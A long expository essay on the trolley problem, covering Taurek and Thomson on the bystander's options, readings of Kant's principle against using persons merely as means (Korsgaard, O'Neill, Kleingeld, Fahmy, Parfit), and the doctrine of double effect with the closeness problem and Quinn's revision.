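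The argument explains what one could say to the workman on the side track without weighing his death against other people's. Each worker need only consider his own chances. But Graham points out that the man on the footbridge might be a worker too, taking his lunch break. Suppose six workers draw lots for five places on the track and one on the bridge, where the worker carries equipment heavy enough to stop a trolley. Each worker's risk of death is 5/6 if nobody pushes and 1/6 if bystanders always push. Six people who don't yet know which of them will be healthy and which will need organs could make the same calculation about letting surgeons kill one to save five.

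So without a further premise, the argument justifies pushing as well. One could add that an advance interest counts only where the means are acceptable, but then that premise alone would distinguish the lever from the push. FitzPatrick's approach may be more promising. As Lillehammer describes it, he appeals to reasonable norms for sharing the risk of innocent deaths in public places. People who use streets and railways might accept a norm that lets others steer a danger away from a crowd, but not one that lets others throw them in front of it. He would need to show that this norm is more reasonable than one that allows throwing, which would reduce everybody's risk by just as much.

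The lottery raises another problem if one man always works on the side track. A policy of turning the trolley never benefits him, and in an emergency like this one it raises his risk of death from zero to certainty. Yet most people who would pull the lever would do so without first checking how the workers were assigned to the tracks.

### Does it matter that there are five?

All these arguments depend on the claim that five deaths are worse than one. The philosopher John Taurek denied this in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He discussed a choice like Foot's case of the scarce drug, where each of the six people stands to lose only his own life. Taurek thought there was no point of view from which the five losses add up to something worse, and he would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. Anscombe had only said that the doctor does no wrong by saving the one.

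Taurek was writing about whom to save, not whom to kill, but Thomson thought he might also tell the trolley driver to toss a coin. Five people would then die half the time and one person the other half, an average of three deaths instead of the one if the driver always turned. If the six workers had drawn lots for their places, the coin toss would give each of them a 1/2 risk of dying, three times the risk if the driver always turned. The same argument would still support tossing a coin if there were a thousand people on the main track instead of five.

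Accepting all this would not solve the trolley problem. Thomson doubted that anyone would tell the surgeon to toss a coin to decide whether to cut up his healthy patient. Taurek's followers would therefore have to explain why the driver may toss a coin to decide whether to kill one person, but the surgeon may not.

### Thomson changes her mind

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson gave the bystander a third option. She can let the five die, kill the workman by turning the trolley onto his track, or kill herself by turning it onto the track where she is standing.

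Thomson thought that the bystander may not kill the workman. If you want to do a good deed and can bear the burden yourself, you may not impose it on someone else instead. But morality doesn't require anybody to die for five strangers, so the bystander may let the five die. In a passage quoted on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Thomson called a willingness to die simply on learning that it would save five others a sign of "a serious moral defect".

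Without the track on the left, the bystander can no longer turn the trolley onto herself. Most of us would not have done that anyway, and Thomson said that a bystander like that cannot "decently regard himself as entitled" to sacrifice the workman instead. A more generous bystander would have sacrificed herself, but she can't assume that the workman is equally generous, and he doesn't have to be. Since doing nothing is permissible, Thomson concluded that the bystander must not turn the trolley. On this view, the bystander is in the same position as the surgeon, and Foot's distinction between killing and letting die explains both cases. The driver still has to turn the trolley, because otherwise he will kill five people.

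This contains two arguments, which Shaver (2011) addresses separately in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*. One depends on what the bystander would have been willing to do. Suppose you would not accept a blackened toenail to save five lives. Perhaps you can't decently regard yourself as entitled to blacken someone else's toenail to save them, but you should still do it. Similarly, a president who dodged the draft may be in no position to lecture anyone about service, but whether he should introduce a draft depends on the country's needs. Shaver adds that if a selfish bystander were disqualified, she could look for someone braver to pull the lever.

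The other argument depends only on the fact that the workman had not agreed to die. Shaver finds this disappointing, because the third option then has no role in the argument. People already knew that the workman had not agreed, and most still thought that the bystander may turn the trolley.

Kamm gives examples in which we may impose burdens on people who have not agreed to them and would do no wrong by refusing. A government may draft soldiers who would not have volunteered. A witness may give evidence that convicts a man who had no duty to testify against himself. You may put a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it towards someone else. A defender of Thomson can say that armies and courts have a special authority that bystanders lack. The shield is a much better comparison, but it is so similar to the lever that anyone who has come to doubt that a bystander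 may pull the lever may also doubt that he may use the shield.

Graham considers a case of outright killing, based on a famous one by Bernard Williams. A sheriff is about to execute five innocent boys in a Swedish village. He offers to release four of them if a visitor, Chang, will shoot the fifth, Sven. Sven refuses permission because the sheriff will kill Sven's sister if he consents. Graham thinks Chang may shoot him anyway. If so, killing without consent can be permissible even when doing nothing is also permissible. However, this case differs from the bystander's because Sven will die whatever Chang does, while the workman will live if the bystander leaves the lever alone.

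Graham's better reply accepts what Thomson said about the three options but gives a different reason for it. The workman has a right that the bystander not kill him, but she has no such right against herself. With three options, she can save the five without infringing anyone's rights by turning the trolley onto herself, so she may not choose an option that does infringe someone's rights. This reason doesn't settle whether she may turn the trolley onto the workman when she has only two options, because she then has no way to save the five without infringing someone's rights.

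To support this, Graham replaces the bystander on the left-hand track with a stranger who has freely agreed to die. It would still be wrong to turn the trolley onto the unwilling workman. Thomson's rule about bearing the burden of one's own good deeds can't explain why, because the bystander bears no burden in either case. Graham's explanation does account for it, and it removes the main support for Thomson's step from the case with three options to the case with two.

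FitzPatrick attacked the same step in a 2009 reply to Thomson. According to Shaver, he argued that our disapproval of people who impose the burden of their good deeds on others comes from cases that don't involve diverting a threat, so we can't use it to judge cases where harm to someone is a side effect of diverting one. He also argued that the bystander can respect the workman as an equal and still turn the trolley. Shaver thinks Thomson could reply that she relied only on our agreement about the three options, though Graham's explanation would counter that reply. In *Shunted trolleys and other diversions* (2023), FitzPatrick argued that minor revisions to Foot's theory would solve the trolley problem.

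Kamm also objects to Thomson's claim that the driver must not kill five if he can kill one instead. That claim would allow him to press the button that tips a man off the bridge, and Kamm thinks pressing it would be wrong. If she is right, something about how a person kills matters even when he will otherwise kill others, and Foot's distinction cannot be the whole answer.

Kamm also thinks that Thomson did not give the best argument for her own conclusion. Suppose a trolley is heading for eight people. A bystander can turn it towards one man, or towards a machine she owns that is keeping five other people alive and that she has no duty to provide. Kamm thinks she should turn it towards the machine. That means letting five die to avoid killing one, which makes it puzzling that she may kill one to save five in the ordinary case. Kamm's tentative explanation is that people have a complaint if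 a trolley runs them over, but not if someone withdraws help that she was free to refuse. On this view, only the loss of lives that people have a claim to keep would justify turning a trolley onto somebody else.

### May she, or must she?

Most of this argument has been about whether the bystander *may* turn the trolley. An act consequentialist says that she must. Ross's view implies the same if saving the five is the weightier duty, since he holds that we ought to do whatever our weightiest duty requires. In 1985 Thomson took the middle position that the bystander may turn the trolley but does not have to. She agreed with people who feel uneasy about turning it and deny that morality demands it, because turning it would wrong the workman.

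Helen Frowe argues that the bystander must turn the trolley. According to Graham's reply, as Lillehammer reports it, her argument depends on a duty to prevent harm to others when we can do so without violating anyone's rights or bearing an unreasonable burden. Graham finds this premise implausible. Some duty to rescue is hard to deny, though. Simkulet (2013), in *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation*, points out that if the side track were empty, a bystander who left the lever alone would surely wrong the five. Those who think the bystander may refuse when a man is on the side track must hold that having to kill him is reason enough to refuse.

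Kamm is willing to say that the driver has a duty to turn the trolley, while the bystander may turn it but doesn't have to. But she has some doubts about the driver's duty. If his brakes failed through no fault of his own, and he said he could not deliberately do something that would kill a man, she doubts we would accuse him of treating the five unjustly.

In her view, the permission to turn the trolley need not come from anyone's duty to turn it. Suppose a stranger needs to get to hospital and the only car belongs to someone else. You may take the car without asking, whether or not you had a duty to drive the stranger there, because the stranger's need overrides the owner's claim. In the same way, the danger to the five could make it permissible for anyone to turn the trolley, even if only the driver is obliged to.

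The workman has no duty to let the trolley hit him. Kamm thinks that if the workman has a switch of his own, he may send the trolley back, even though the bystander did nothing wrong in turning it towards him.

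## The lying promise: what Kant meant by using a person merely as a means

Thomson and Kamm looked for the difference between the surgeon and the bystander in how each brings about a death. Many people would say more simply that the surgeon acts wrongly because he uses his patient. Immanuel Kant gave this objection a central place in moral theory in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785).

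Kant thought that all our duties follow from one principle, the categorical imperative, which binds us whatever we want. He stated it in several ways, and Parfit (2002) calls one of them, the formula of humanity, the "best-loved". It requires us to use humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Philosophers often treat the last part by itself as a constraint, called the means principle.

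The principle seems to condemn the surgeon, but much depends on the word "merely", whose meaning Kant's readers still dispute.

### The words of the formula

Kleingeld explains in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* that Kant uses "humanity" to mean the capacity to act on rational principles and to choose ends independently of one's inclinations, not the human species or kindness. Kant thought this capacity distinguishes people from other animals. Because nobody can separate it from the rest of a person, he also writes of using a person. Taking a man's kidney is using the man, just as running a program on a computer is using the computer.

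The formula makes no exception for race, but Kant did not always apply it to everyone. Kleingeld (2024) notes in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* that while writing the *Groundwork*, Kant defended the enslavement of Africans and indigenous Americans on the grounds that they were less capable of thought and action. She believes he gave up this racial hierarchy in the mid-1790s.

A means has value because of what it helps bring about, which may in turn be a means to something else. McCarty (2014), in *The Formula of Humanity*, points out that it is foolish to trade the end of such a chain for something earlier in it, as you would if you gave the devil all your prospects of happiness for a new car. Kant puts humanity at the end of every chain, beyond even happiness. People already exist, so humanity is not an end to be produced, as a house is. Kant calls it a "limiting condition", which restricts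 how we may pursue the ends we do want to produce.

Kant's argument for giving humanity this status is short. Each of us regards himself as an end in itself, every other rational being does so for the same reason, and so rational beings *are* ends in themselves. McCarty finds it unclear how this conclusion follows from what everyone thinks about himself. Some later Kantians argue instead that I can't value anything without regarding my own humanity as the source of its value. Critics reply that, by the same reasoning, I couldn't think anything evil without regarding myself as evil, and that valuing my own humanity doesn't commit me to valuing yours. The arguments for the formula are weaker than its popularity suggests.

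Kant's formula forbids using people *merely* as a means, but using people is not wrong in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* gives the example of a customer who uses a waiter to get dinner while the waiter uses the customer to get a tip. Kant's own example was a mason, whom you use to build a house while he uses you to earn money.

People can also benefit from others, or push them around, without using them. A runner who enjoys a stranger's singing is not using the singer. An usher at a concert who shoves a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall from the balcony does something to the spectator for the sake of an end, but she does not use the spectator, who is only in her way. Samuel Kerstein, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, has therefore proposed that an agent uses someone only if she intends that person's presence or participation to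 contribute to her end. The surgeon uses his patient in this sense because he needs the organs, but the bystander at the lever does not use the workman, whom he does not need.

### The borrower and the lender

Kant says little about what "merely" adds, and most readings rest on a single example. A man needs money and considers borrowing it by promising to repay it, though he knows he will not. Kant describes him by his maxim, the principle on which a person acts, which states what he does and for what end. The borrower's maxim is roughly that whenever he thinks he needs money, he will get a loan by promising to repay it, knowing that he never will.

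Kant thinks the borrower will see at once that he wants to use the lender merely as a means. The lender "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him", and so cannot "himself contain the end of this action". Kant hints here at two reasons why the lender is used merely as a means. He can't agree to how the borrower treats him, and he can't share the borrower's end. The lender thinks he is lending his money for a while, but the borrower's end is to keep it.

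In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard (1986) takes "cannot" strictly, to mean that the lender is unable to agree, not that he would object. If you steal something I was about to give you, I may not mind, but you have still used me merely as a means.

Suppose the lender knows the promise is false but wants the borrower to have the money anyway. If he tells the borrower to forget the promise and take the money, he is giving a handout. If he says nothing, he is only pretending to accept the promise. Either way, he does not accept a false promise, since a false promise works only on someone who doesn't know it is false. Korsgaard compares the liar to someone working a machine. The borrower considers which lever will make the lender's reason deliver the money, and so treats that reason as a tool.

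This explains well what is wrong with lying to get a loan, but it doesn't yet give us a test for cases involving surgeons and waiters. For that, we need to know what kind of agreement matters and in what sense a person "cannot" share someone else's end.

### Sharing an end

Thomas Hill thinks a lender logically cannot share the borrower's end of keeping the money for good, because someone who hands over money without expecting it back is giving it, not lending it. This explanation fits Kant's example closely, but not a mugging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who plans to give $100 to a certain man. He threatens her with a gun, and she hands over $100 in fear without recognising him. She shares his end of having her money, yet he surely uses her merely as a means.

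On Korsgaard's version, the lender can't share the borrower's end because the borrower's conduct prevents the lender from choosing whether to contribute to it. This also covers the mugging. But suppose some young men are lost on a mountain without water. They spot a hiker who knows the way and secretly follow him down because they are too embarrassed to be seen. He never gets to choose whether to guide them, though it's hard to believe that they wrong him. Lina Papadaki suggests adding that the person must have a *right* to make the choice. The hiker may well have no such right, but we would then need a theory of rights before we could apply the test.

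The impossibility might instead be a matter of practical reason. Kant thought it irrational to pursue an end while willing something that would make that end impossible to achieve. A man who wants to attend his daughter's wedding cannot rationally also will that a surgeon take out his heart and lungs. If he would not give up the wedding even after learning whom his organs could save, he cannot share the surgeon's end.

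This is a promising account of Surgeon, but it would also make it wrong to try to win at tennis. Kerstein (2009), in *Treating Others Merely as Means*, describes a player who tries to win a tournament by beating his opponent. The opponent wants first place for himself, so he can't share this end, and the player would be using him merely as a means even if he followed every rule. Appealing to a further end that both players share, such as a good match, doesn't avoid the problem, because a lying borrower may also have a further end that the lender shares, such as curing cancer, and this doesn't excuse the lie.

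### The chance to refuse

Onora O'Neill builds on Kant's other hint. On her reading, people can consent to something only if they could also prevent it by refusing. A repairman who lies about what is wrong with a customer's refrigerator gives her no real chance to refuse, because she doesn't know what he is doing. A mugger doesn't hide what he is doing, but he will take the money whatever his victim says. Deception and coercion both leave the victim unable to prevent what happens by refusing. Tennis players don't use each other merely as means on this account, since a player who doesn't want to compete can withdraw.

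If we treat people merely as a means whenever they can't consent to what we do, a passer-by who resuscitates a collapsed jogger seems to treat her merely as a means and to do wrong. We could restrict the test to agents who have themselves made consent impossible. Then a man who assaults a woman would not count as treating her merely as a means if somebody else had drugged her. The restricted test would still condemn a husband who lies to his sister-in-law to keep his wife's birthday party a surprise.

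Kleingeld raises an objection that matters more for the surgeon. If the only question is whether the nature of the act allows consent, a surgeon who never asked his patient would not be using him merely as a means, because an extraordinarily generous patient *could* agree to die so that five others might have his organs. Kleingeld directs this objection at Korsgaard, who also asks whether the other person can assent.

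Korsgaard's paper suggests a reply. She writes that you cannot wrest from me what I freely give you, so nobody can assent to having his organs taken by force. But whether assent is possible depends on how we describe the surgeon's act. The patient could agree to let the surgeon use his organs to save five people, but not to have them seized. We can't tell from Kant's example which description to use.

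### Asking first

A simpler view is that you use someone merely as a means if you use him without his actual consent. On this view, the surgeon acts wrongly regardless of what his patient might have agreed to. The view also fits a remark Kant made in his lectures while writing the *Groundwork*, that a servant whom I hire "must also will it".

According to Kleingeld, however, actual consent is necessary but not enough. She imagines a genocidal dictator who subjects prisoners to dangerous medical experiments. One prisoner, a convinced utilitarian, consents because he thinks the benefits to humanity will outweigh his agony, but the dictator would have used him anyway. It would be odd to say that she uses every prisoner except him merely as a means.

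Kleingeld therefore looks for the consent condition in the agent's own principles. You use another person merely as a means, on her account, if and only if you meet two conditions:

- You use the person as a means to your ends.
- You do not, as a matter of moral principle, make this use conditional on the person's genuine, actual consent to it.

The dictator would fail this test even if she took only volunteers, if her reason for doing so was that it amused her, since she could just as easily have picked the prisoners who protested the loudest. A careful medical researcher passes even if a subject's identical twin has tricked her by giving consent in the subject's place.

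Kleingeld denies that the passer-by uses the jogger at all. His end is to save her life, and his means is the resuscitation. Kleingeld blames the confusion on two influential English translations in which Kant forbids "treating" people merely as means, a broader term than "using".

That answer won't work for every unconscious patient. Suppose a badly injured man arrives at a hospital unconscious, and the doctor judges that only an experimental technique can save him, so she includes him in a study of it. She is using him without his consent. Kleingeld replies that rescuers may presume that people who suddenly collapse want to go on living, unless there is evidence otherwise, such as a living will. This presumption covers the treatment but not the study, so the researchers should ask for his consent as soon as they can and exclude his data if he refuses.

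This seems right about hospitals, but in ordinary life we use people in ways that nobody would think to ask permission for. In an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, you stand so that another person blocks the sun from your eyes. Perhaps you may presume that he doesn't mind, but even if he did, it is far from clear that he would have any say over who stands in his shadow.

Kleingeld's account may also seem to make too much depend on motives. She describes a man who roams the parks looking for unconscious joggers to save because he wants to be famous. He uses them merely as means, but Kleingeld accepts that he may save them. She compares him to Kant's shopkeeper, who charges children the proper price only out of self-interest. The shopkeeper's action accords with duty, though his maxim is bad.

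Some acts, however, cannot be performed without using somebody merely as a means. Kleingeld thinks these are wrong whatever the details of the agent's maxim. In her example, the surgeon acts against duty whether he takes the organs for money or out of utilitarian conviction.

O'Neill and Kleingeld assume that Kant was writing about consent. Kahn doubts this in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*. In the passage about the lender, Kant uses the German verb *einstimmen*, which Kahn would translate as something like "align" or "attune". Kahn lists twenty passages in which Kant uses the verb or a related word, and "consent" would make little sense in most of them. Kleingeld's reading can withstand this objection, because her evidence about servants does not depend on that verb.

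Kahn also points out that a servile person may agree to let others use him merely as a means, which Kant thought violated a duty to oneself. This is more awkward for Kleingeld's definition. She says we must not ask people to consent to things they ought to refuse, but that looks like a separate rule rather than part of the definition. Kahn concludes that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define using someone merely as a means, and that we have to judge each act directly, considering the agent's intentions, circumstances and culture. That may be faithful to Kant, but it would give little help to two people who disagree about a trolley case.

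### Broken duties and mere tools

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Melissa Fahmy holds that one person uses another merely as a means if and only if she uses him and thereby violates a duty she owes him. This definition resolves nearly all the awkward cases. The lying borrower violates such a duty, but the tennis player, the lost hikers, the person avoiding the sun and the doctor who saves an unconscious patient violate no duty to anyone.

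But we have to know what our duties are before we can apply this test. It won't help someone who is unsure whether the surgeon may operate, because the surgeon fails it only if he has a duty to his patient not to take the patient's organs, even to save five others. Fahmy can appeal to Kant's idea that persons have a dignity that demands respect. Then that dignity explains why the surgeon must not operate, and "merely as a means" only names the kind of wrong he would do.

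Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), took "merely" more literally. On his rough definition, we use someone merely as a means if we use him and also regard him as a mere tool, ignoring his well-being and his moral claims. A kidnapper who would do anything to her victim for the ransom fits this definition. So does a gangster who sees a barista only as a way of getting coffee and would treat her in whatever way best served his interests. But he pays for his coffee like anyone else, and he does nothing wrong in buying it.

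Parfit's definition also does not cover Kant's own example. A lying borrower might be someone who would never murder the lender's family, and who would not even make the false promise if it were likely to bankrupt the lender. He has some concern for the lender and does not regard him as a mere tool, but Kant would still say that he uses the lender merely as a means. The definition describes an ugly attitude that does not always lead people to act wrongly and that they need not have in order to cheat someone.

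Parfit had another proposal, that we do not use people merely as means if we treat them only in ways to which they could *rationally* consent. He believed that a person can have sufficient reason to accept a great loss when it does enough good for others. The surgeon's patient and the man on the footbridge might then be able to consent rationally to dying for five strangers, even if they are begging for their lives. This is hard to defend as a reading of Kant. Kleingeld points out that Kant never permits killing, stealing or false promises on the grounds that the victim could rationally have agreed.

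Most of the counterexamples in this debate show that some test is too broad, because it counts joggers, tennis opponents or passing strangers as victims, but they don't help defend the surgeon. He fails any test that asks what his patient actually agreed to, and passes only when the test is what the patient could have agreed to. Kleingeld's account has a further advantage over Fahmy's in this case, because it explains what the surgeon does wrong without first assuming that he has a duty not to operate.

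### Wrongs that use nobody

The formula also requires us to treat humanity as an end, and people can fail to do this without using anyone. Suppose you are drowning, and a man who could easily save you walks on because his policy is never to help. He is not using you, because nothing he is doing depends on you.

Kant applied the formula to four examples. One man kills himself to escape his misery, and another makes the lying promise. Kant thought that the first man uses himself merely as a means and that the second uses the lender this way. A third man lets his talents go to waste, and a fourth refuses to help people in need. On Kleingeld's reading, these two use nobody merely as a means, but they fail to promote humanity as an end.

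The examples also illustrate Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties. Perfect duties, such as the duty not to make lying promises, are strict and concern definite acts. Imperfect duties require us to adopt an end, such as the happiness of others, but leave us some freedom in how we serve it. McCarty notes that, in Kant's later view, the moral law can't fix how much each of us must sacrifice for other people's happiness.

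Some wrongs allow no latitude even though they use nobody. Irina Schumski raised the case of someone who drives recklessly for fun. He uses nobody, but he has no discretion about whether to stop. Kleingeld answers that latitude applies only to the ways of acting on a good maxim, such as a maxim of helping others, and never to acting on a bad one.

Allen Wood thinks that readers make "far too much" of the means principle, and that the requirement to treat people as ends is sufficient by itself. Kleingeld replies that Kant would then have had no reason to divide his four examples into pairs, since the men in all of them fail to treat humanity as an end. She seems to be right that violating the means principle is a distinct kind of wrong, but Wood's remark is a useful warning against treating the principle as the whole of Kant's ethics.

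An act can satisfy the means principle and still be wrong. In Foot's case of the narrow road, a rescuer who drove over the trapped man would act wrongly, but she would not be using him, because she would be delighted to find the road empty. The bystander who pulls the lever does not use the workman either, so the means principle does not forbid her to pull it, but pulling it could still be wrong for another reason.

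### Must the rule be absolute?

Kant wrote that we must never use humanity merely as a means, and he allowed no exceptions for good results. Kerstein's encyclopedia entry tests this with a case in which a man escapes two muggers by pushing one into the other. The man uses the mugger he pushes, who has no chance to refuse, but few people would say he acts wrongly.

One could make an exception for anyone who uses a person to prevent himself or somebody else from suffering the same treatment. That would clear the man with the muggers. But unless the exception covered only the use of attackers, it would also permit using an innocent bystander to protect other people, which is what a constraint is meant to rule out.

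Korsgaard would deal with such cases differently. She thinks that Kant described how people should treat one another in an ideal world, and that we need special principles for dealing with evil. For example, a person may resist force with force. This does not seem to excuse the surgeon, since his healthy patient has not attacked anybody.

In another of the encyclopedia's cases, the only way to save a million people from a nuclear attack is to use one person without asking. The victim is innocent, so self-defence can't justify this. Kerstein prefers to say that we always have a strong moral reason not to use people merely as means, but that other moral reasons can outweigh it. On this view, someone has to decide how much good is enough to outweigh that reason.

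Kleingeld defends a reading of Kant on which it is never right to use a person against his objections, even for an end that morality requires us to pursue. If a rich miser will not give to the poor, it is still wrong to steal from him on their behalf. We have to find a permissible way to help them, and Kant thought a just state should provide for people who cannot meet their own basic needs. Kleingeld worries that if the poor's needs can override the miser's refusal, stealing is no longer strictly forbidden. But she does not claim to have shown that Kant was right to forbid it absolutely, and the welfare solution does not extend to cases such as a nuclear attack.

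How plausible "never" is depends partly on how broadly we read the rest of the rule. The word is much too strong if the rule covers every use without consent, including our use of the stranger who blocks the sun. But if the rule covers only uses that violate a duty, as Fahmy proposes, "never" is easy to accept, because any exceptions will already be part of our duties. Either way, a deontologist can condemn the surgeon without an absolute rule, by holding that saving five lives can't justify using his patient, even if saving a million could.

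## The man on the footbridge: why pushing is judged worse than switching

A bystander who pushes a man off a footbridge wants to use his weight to stop the trolley, much as the surgeon wants to use his patient's organs. If the surgeon's act is wrong under the means principle, hers should be too. The principle should also permit pulling the lever, or it could not explain why most people judge that differently from pushing. To apply the principle, we have to ask whether the bystander uses the man as a means, whether he consented, and whether she could have saved the five without him.

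In Footbridge, the bystander uses the heavy man. Kleingeld judges this by her reason for pushing him, which is that his body will stop the trolley. If he were thin, or too heavy for her to move, she would not think of pushing him. Kleingeld also imagines a thin man standing next to the heavy one. The bystander would still be deciding only whether to push the heavy man, since he counts as "the one" only because he could stop a trolley. Nobody would say that she was weighing two lives against five.

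The man on the footbridge has not consented, and the bystander's plan does not depend on his consent. She also needs him, by a test Thomson proposed in 1985, because she could not have saved the five if he had ceased to exist just before she acted.

The workman on the side track has not consented either. But the means principle requires consent only from people we use, and the bystander at the lever does not use him. Her plan is to get the trolley off the main track. If the workman were not there, the plan would work just as well and nobody would die.

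This explains the contrast between pushing and switching, but it doesn't prove that pulling the lever is permissible. Kleingeld suspects that it is, and doubts that Kant's principles make killing one person worse than letting five die when nobody is used merely as a means. But someone who thinks the workman's right to life forbids turning the trolley towards him can accept everything Kleingeld says about using people and still refuse to pull the lever.

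### Intended and foreseen harm

An older explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which Foot was examining when she devised the tram case. The name refers to two effects an act can have, one the agent intends, as an end or a means, and one the agent only foresees.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a man may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life. Later Catholic writers turned it into a list of conditions. In Joseph Mangan's version from 1949, a person may do something that she expects to have a good effect and a bad one if it meets four conditions:

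1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. She intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not her means of producing the good one.
4. She has a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect.

Pulling the lever seems to meet all four conditions of the doctrine of double effect. Moving a trolley from one track to another is neutral in itself, the bystander intends to save the five, the workman's death does nothing to save them, and saving five lives is a serious reason to act. Pushing the man seems to fail the second and third conditions, because the bystander saves the five by having the trolley hit the man.

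The fourth condition keeps the doctrine from excusing every harm a person merely foresees. Foot described merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous, and imagined gravediggers who handed out the same oil to get more work. Only the gravediggers intended anyone to die, but the merchants were murderers too, since earning a living is not a good enough reason to poison people. Michael Walzer added that anyone who causes harm as a side effect must accept some burden or risk to reduce it. If the bystander could shout a warning to the workman as she pulled the lever, she would have to do so.

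The philosopher David Edmonds (2025) defends this explanation of the trolley cases in *Thought experiment 10*. If the person on the side track got free and ran, you would be delighted. But Edmonds writes that "you need the death" of the man on the bridge, because if he bounced off the track and ran away, the trolley would kill the five.

Foot had made a similar comparison between the tram driver and the judge. If the man on the narrow track managed to cling to the tunnel wall, the driver would not "leap off and brain him with a crowbar". A judge whose victim proved hard to hang would have to kill him some other way. But Foot thought this was a poor argument for the doctrine. It shows that a death is more certain when someone's plan requires it, and certainty matters on any theory. The doctrine's defenders have to show that aiming at a death is worse than foreseeing one, even when both deaths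 are equally certain.

### The gas in the hospital

Foot tested the doctrine with her case of doctors who can save five patients only by making a gas that will poison a sixth. The sixth patient's death is of no use to them, and they would be glad if he survived. Making a medicine is a good act, and five people would live while one died, as when the bystander pulls the lever. Making the gas therefore seems to meet all four conditions, but Foot thought it would be wrong, adding that the dead patient's relatives would presumably win if they sued the hospital.

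A defender of the doctrine can reply that it is only one part of morality, and that some other principle forbids making the gas. That may be true, but the other principle would have to forbid making the gas without forbidding pulling the lever. That principle, not the doctrine of double effect, would then explain why the bystander may kill one person to save five when the doctors may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general criticism of this kind, that once we spell out the principles that justify causing a particular harm, the doctrine explains nothing further.

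The gas case is just as much a problem for the means principle, since the doctors don't use the sixth patient. Foot granted that we may find it "particularly revolting" to use someone, but thought this unimportant compared with our reluctance to injure one person in order to help others. Thomson suspected that making the gas is wrong for the same reason as cutting up the surgeon's patient. If so, the reason can't be that the surgeon uses his patient.

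A defender of the means principle can answer that there is more than one way to wrong a person. This is enough to defend the verdict on pushing, but it does not explain why the lever case differs from the gas case. Thomson's account of redirected threats and Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm were attempts to explain that difference.

### What the pusher intends

Edmonds's statement that you need the man's death is not quite right. If he stopped the trolley and walked away with a few bruises, the five would still be saved. The bystander needs his body in front of the trolley, but she does not need him to die, or even to be hurt.

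*Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis* (Fitzpatrick 2014) explains a serious problem for the doctrine. On one plausible view, a person intends only the expected results that explain why she acts. The bystander pushes the man so that he will land in front of the trolley and stop it. His injuries do not help explain why she pushes him, so she merely foresees them. If that is right, the doctrine treats pushing the man the same way as pulling the lever.

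Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, after a remark by Foot. She imagined explorers trapped in a flooding cave behind a fat man who is stuck in its mouth. They blow him out with dynamite and explain that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought supporters of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse, but would find it hard to say how close a harm must be to what we aim at before we count it as intended. Jonathan Bennett offered a similar excuse for a pilot who bombs civilians to terrify their government into surrendering. The pilot needs them only to *seem* dead until the war is over. Stuchlik (2021) writes in *The Closeness Problem* that we can define intentions so finely that almost nobody who does harm needs to intend it.

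One response is that nobody takes such excuses seriously. *Plans and their Accomplishment* describes someone who sets out to kill the first mammal he sees at the zoo, which happens to be a human being. If he says that he intended to kill the mammal and not the human, we all recognise this as sophistry. It is harder to explain what is wrong with the excuse, and attempts to do so have had trouble distinguishing pushing the man from pulling the lever.

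If pushing a man in front of a trolley simply *is* killing him, nobody can intend the push without intending the killing. By the same reasoning, turning a trolley towards a trapped workman is killing him, so the doctrine of double effect would forbid both acts. Lawrence Masek counts as intended everything in the chain of causes that leads to the agent's goal, and he includes the heavy man's injuries in that chain. But the man's bulk stops the trolley, and it would do so equally well if he wore armour that prevented the injuries.

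William FitzPatrick has a more promising proposal. He argues that, given what we know about trolleys, being in front of a moving one so as to stop it constitutes a man's being harmed, whereas moving the trolley to the side track only causes harm to the workman.

Any such account must also avoid condemning too much. McMahan's *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes a woman who can stop a murderous attacker only by firing a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas want to say that she intends to disable him and merely foresees his death. But if killing the civilians is so close to making them seem dead that the bomber must intend it, then killing the attacker is probably too close to disabling him for her merely to foresee it. The doctrine would then condemn the kind of self-defence that Aquinas used it to justify.

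There is also some evidence that people's judgments about what is intended depend partly on what they disapprove of. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone caused a result intentionally when they think the result was bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who turns a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower. Many of us would be tempted to say that he intended the workman's death, though that death did no more to save the flower than the one death in Switch does to save the five. If we call a death intended because we already think the act was wrong, we can't then use the intention to explain why it was wrong.

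### Quinn's repair

Quinn gave up trying to show that the pusher intends harm and instead distinguished two ways we can harm people while pursuing our goals. In *direct* agency, we deliberately involve someone in something to serve our purpose, and that involvement harms him. In *indirect* agency, either we don't intend to involve him for our purpose, or the involvement we intend isn't what harms him. Quinn held that direct agency is harder to justify than equally harmful indirect agency, but not always wrong.

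This takes away the pusher's excuse. She may hope that the man survives, but she puts him in front of the trolley because that will save the five. The bystander at the lever has no plans for the workman. The bomber is also a direct agent, since he intends his bombs to hit the civilians, whatever he hopes will happen to them afterwards. Quinn objects to direct agency because the agent presumes that her victim is "available for one's purposes", which resembles Kant's objection to using people.

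The definition, however, covers some innocent acts. In one of McMahan's examples, you ask your rich uncle to run out in the rain and roll up your car windows, and lightning kills him. You involved him to serve your own purpose, and he died. Quinn avoids this result by applying his doctrine only to acts that would violate someone's rights whatever the agent intended, and asking a favour violates nobody's rights.

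Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, reply with a case that does involve a rights violation. Jack wants Sam out of the library so he can ask Mary for a date. He tells Sam a false story about music at the coffeehouse, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way there. Jack has violated Sam's right not to be deceived, so he seems to be a direct agent of Sam's death, although he only told a small lie.

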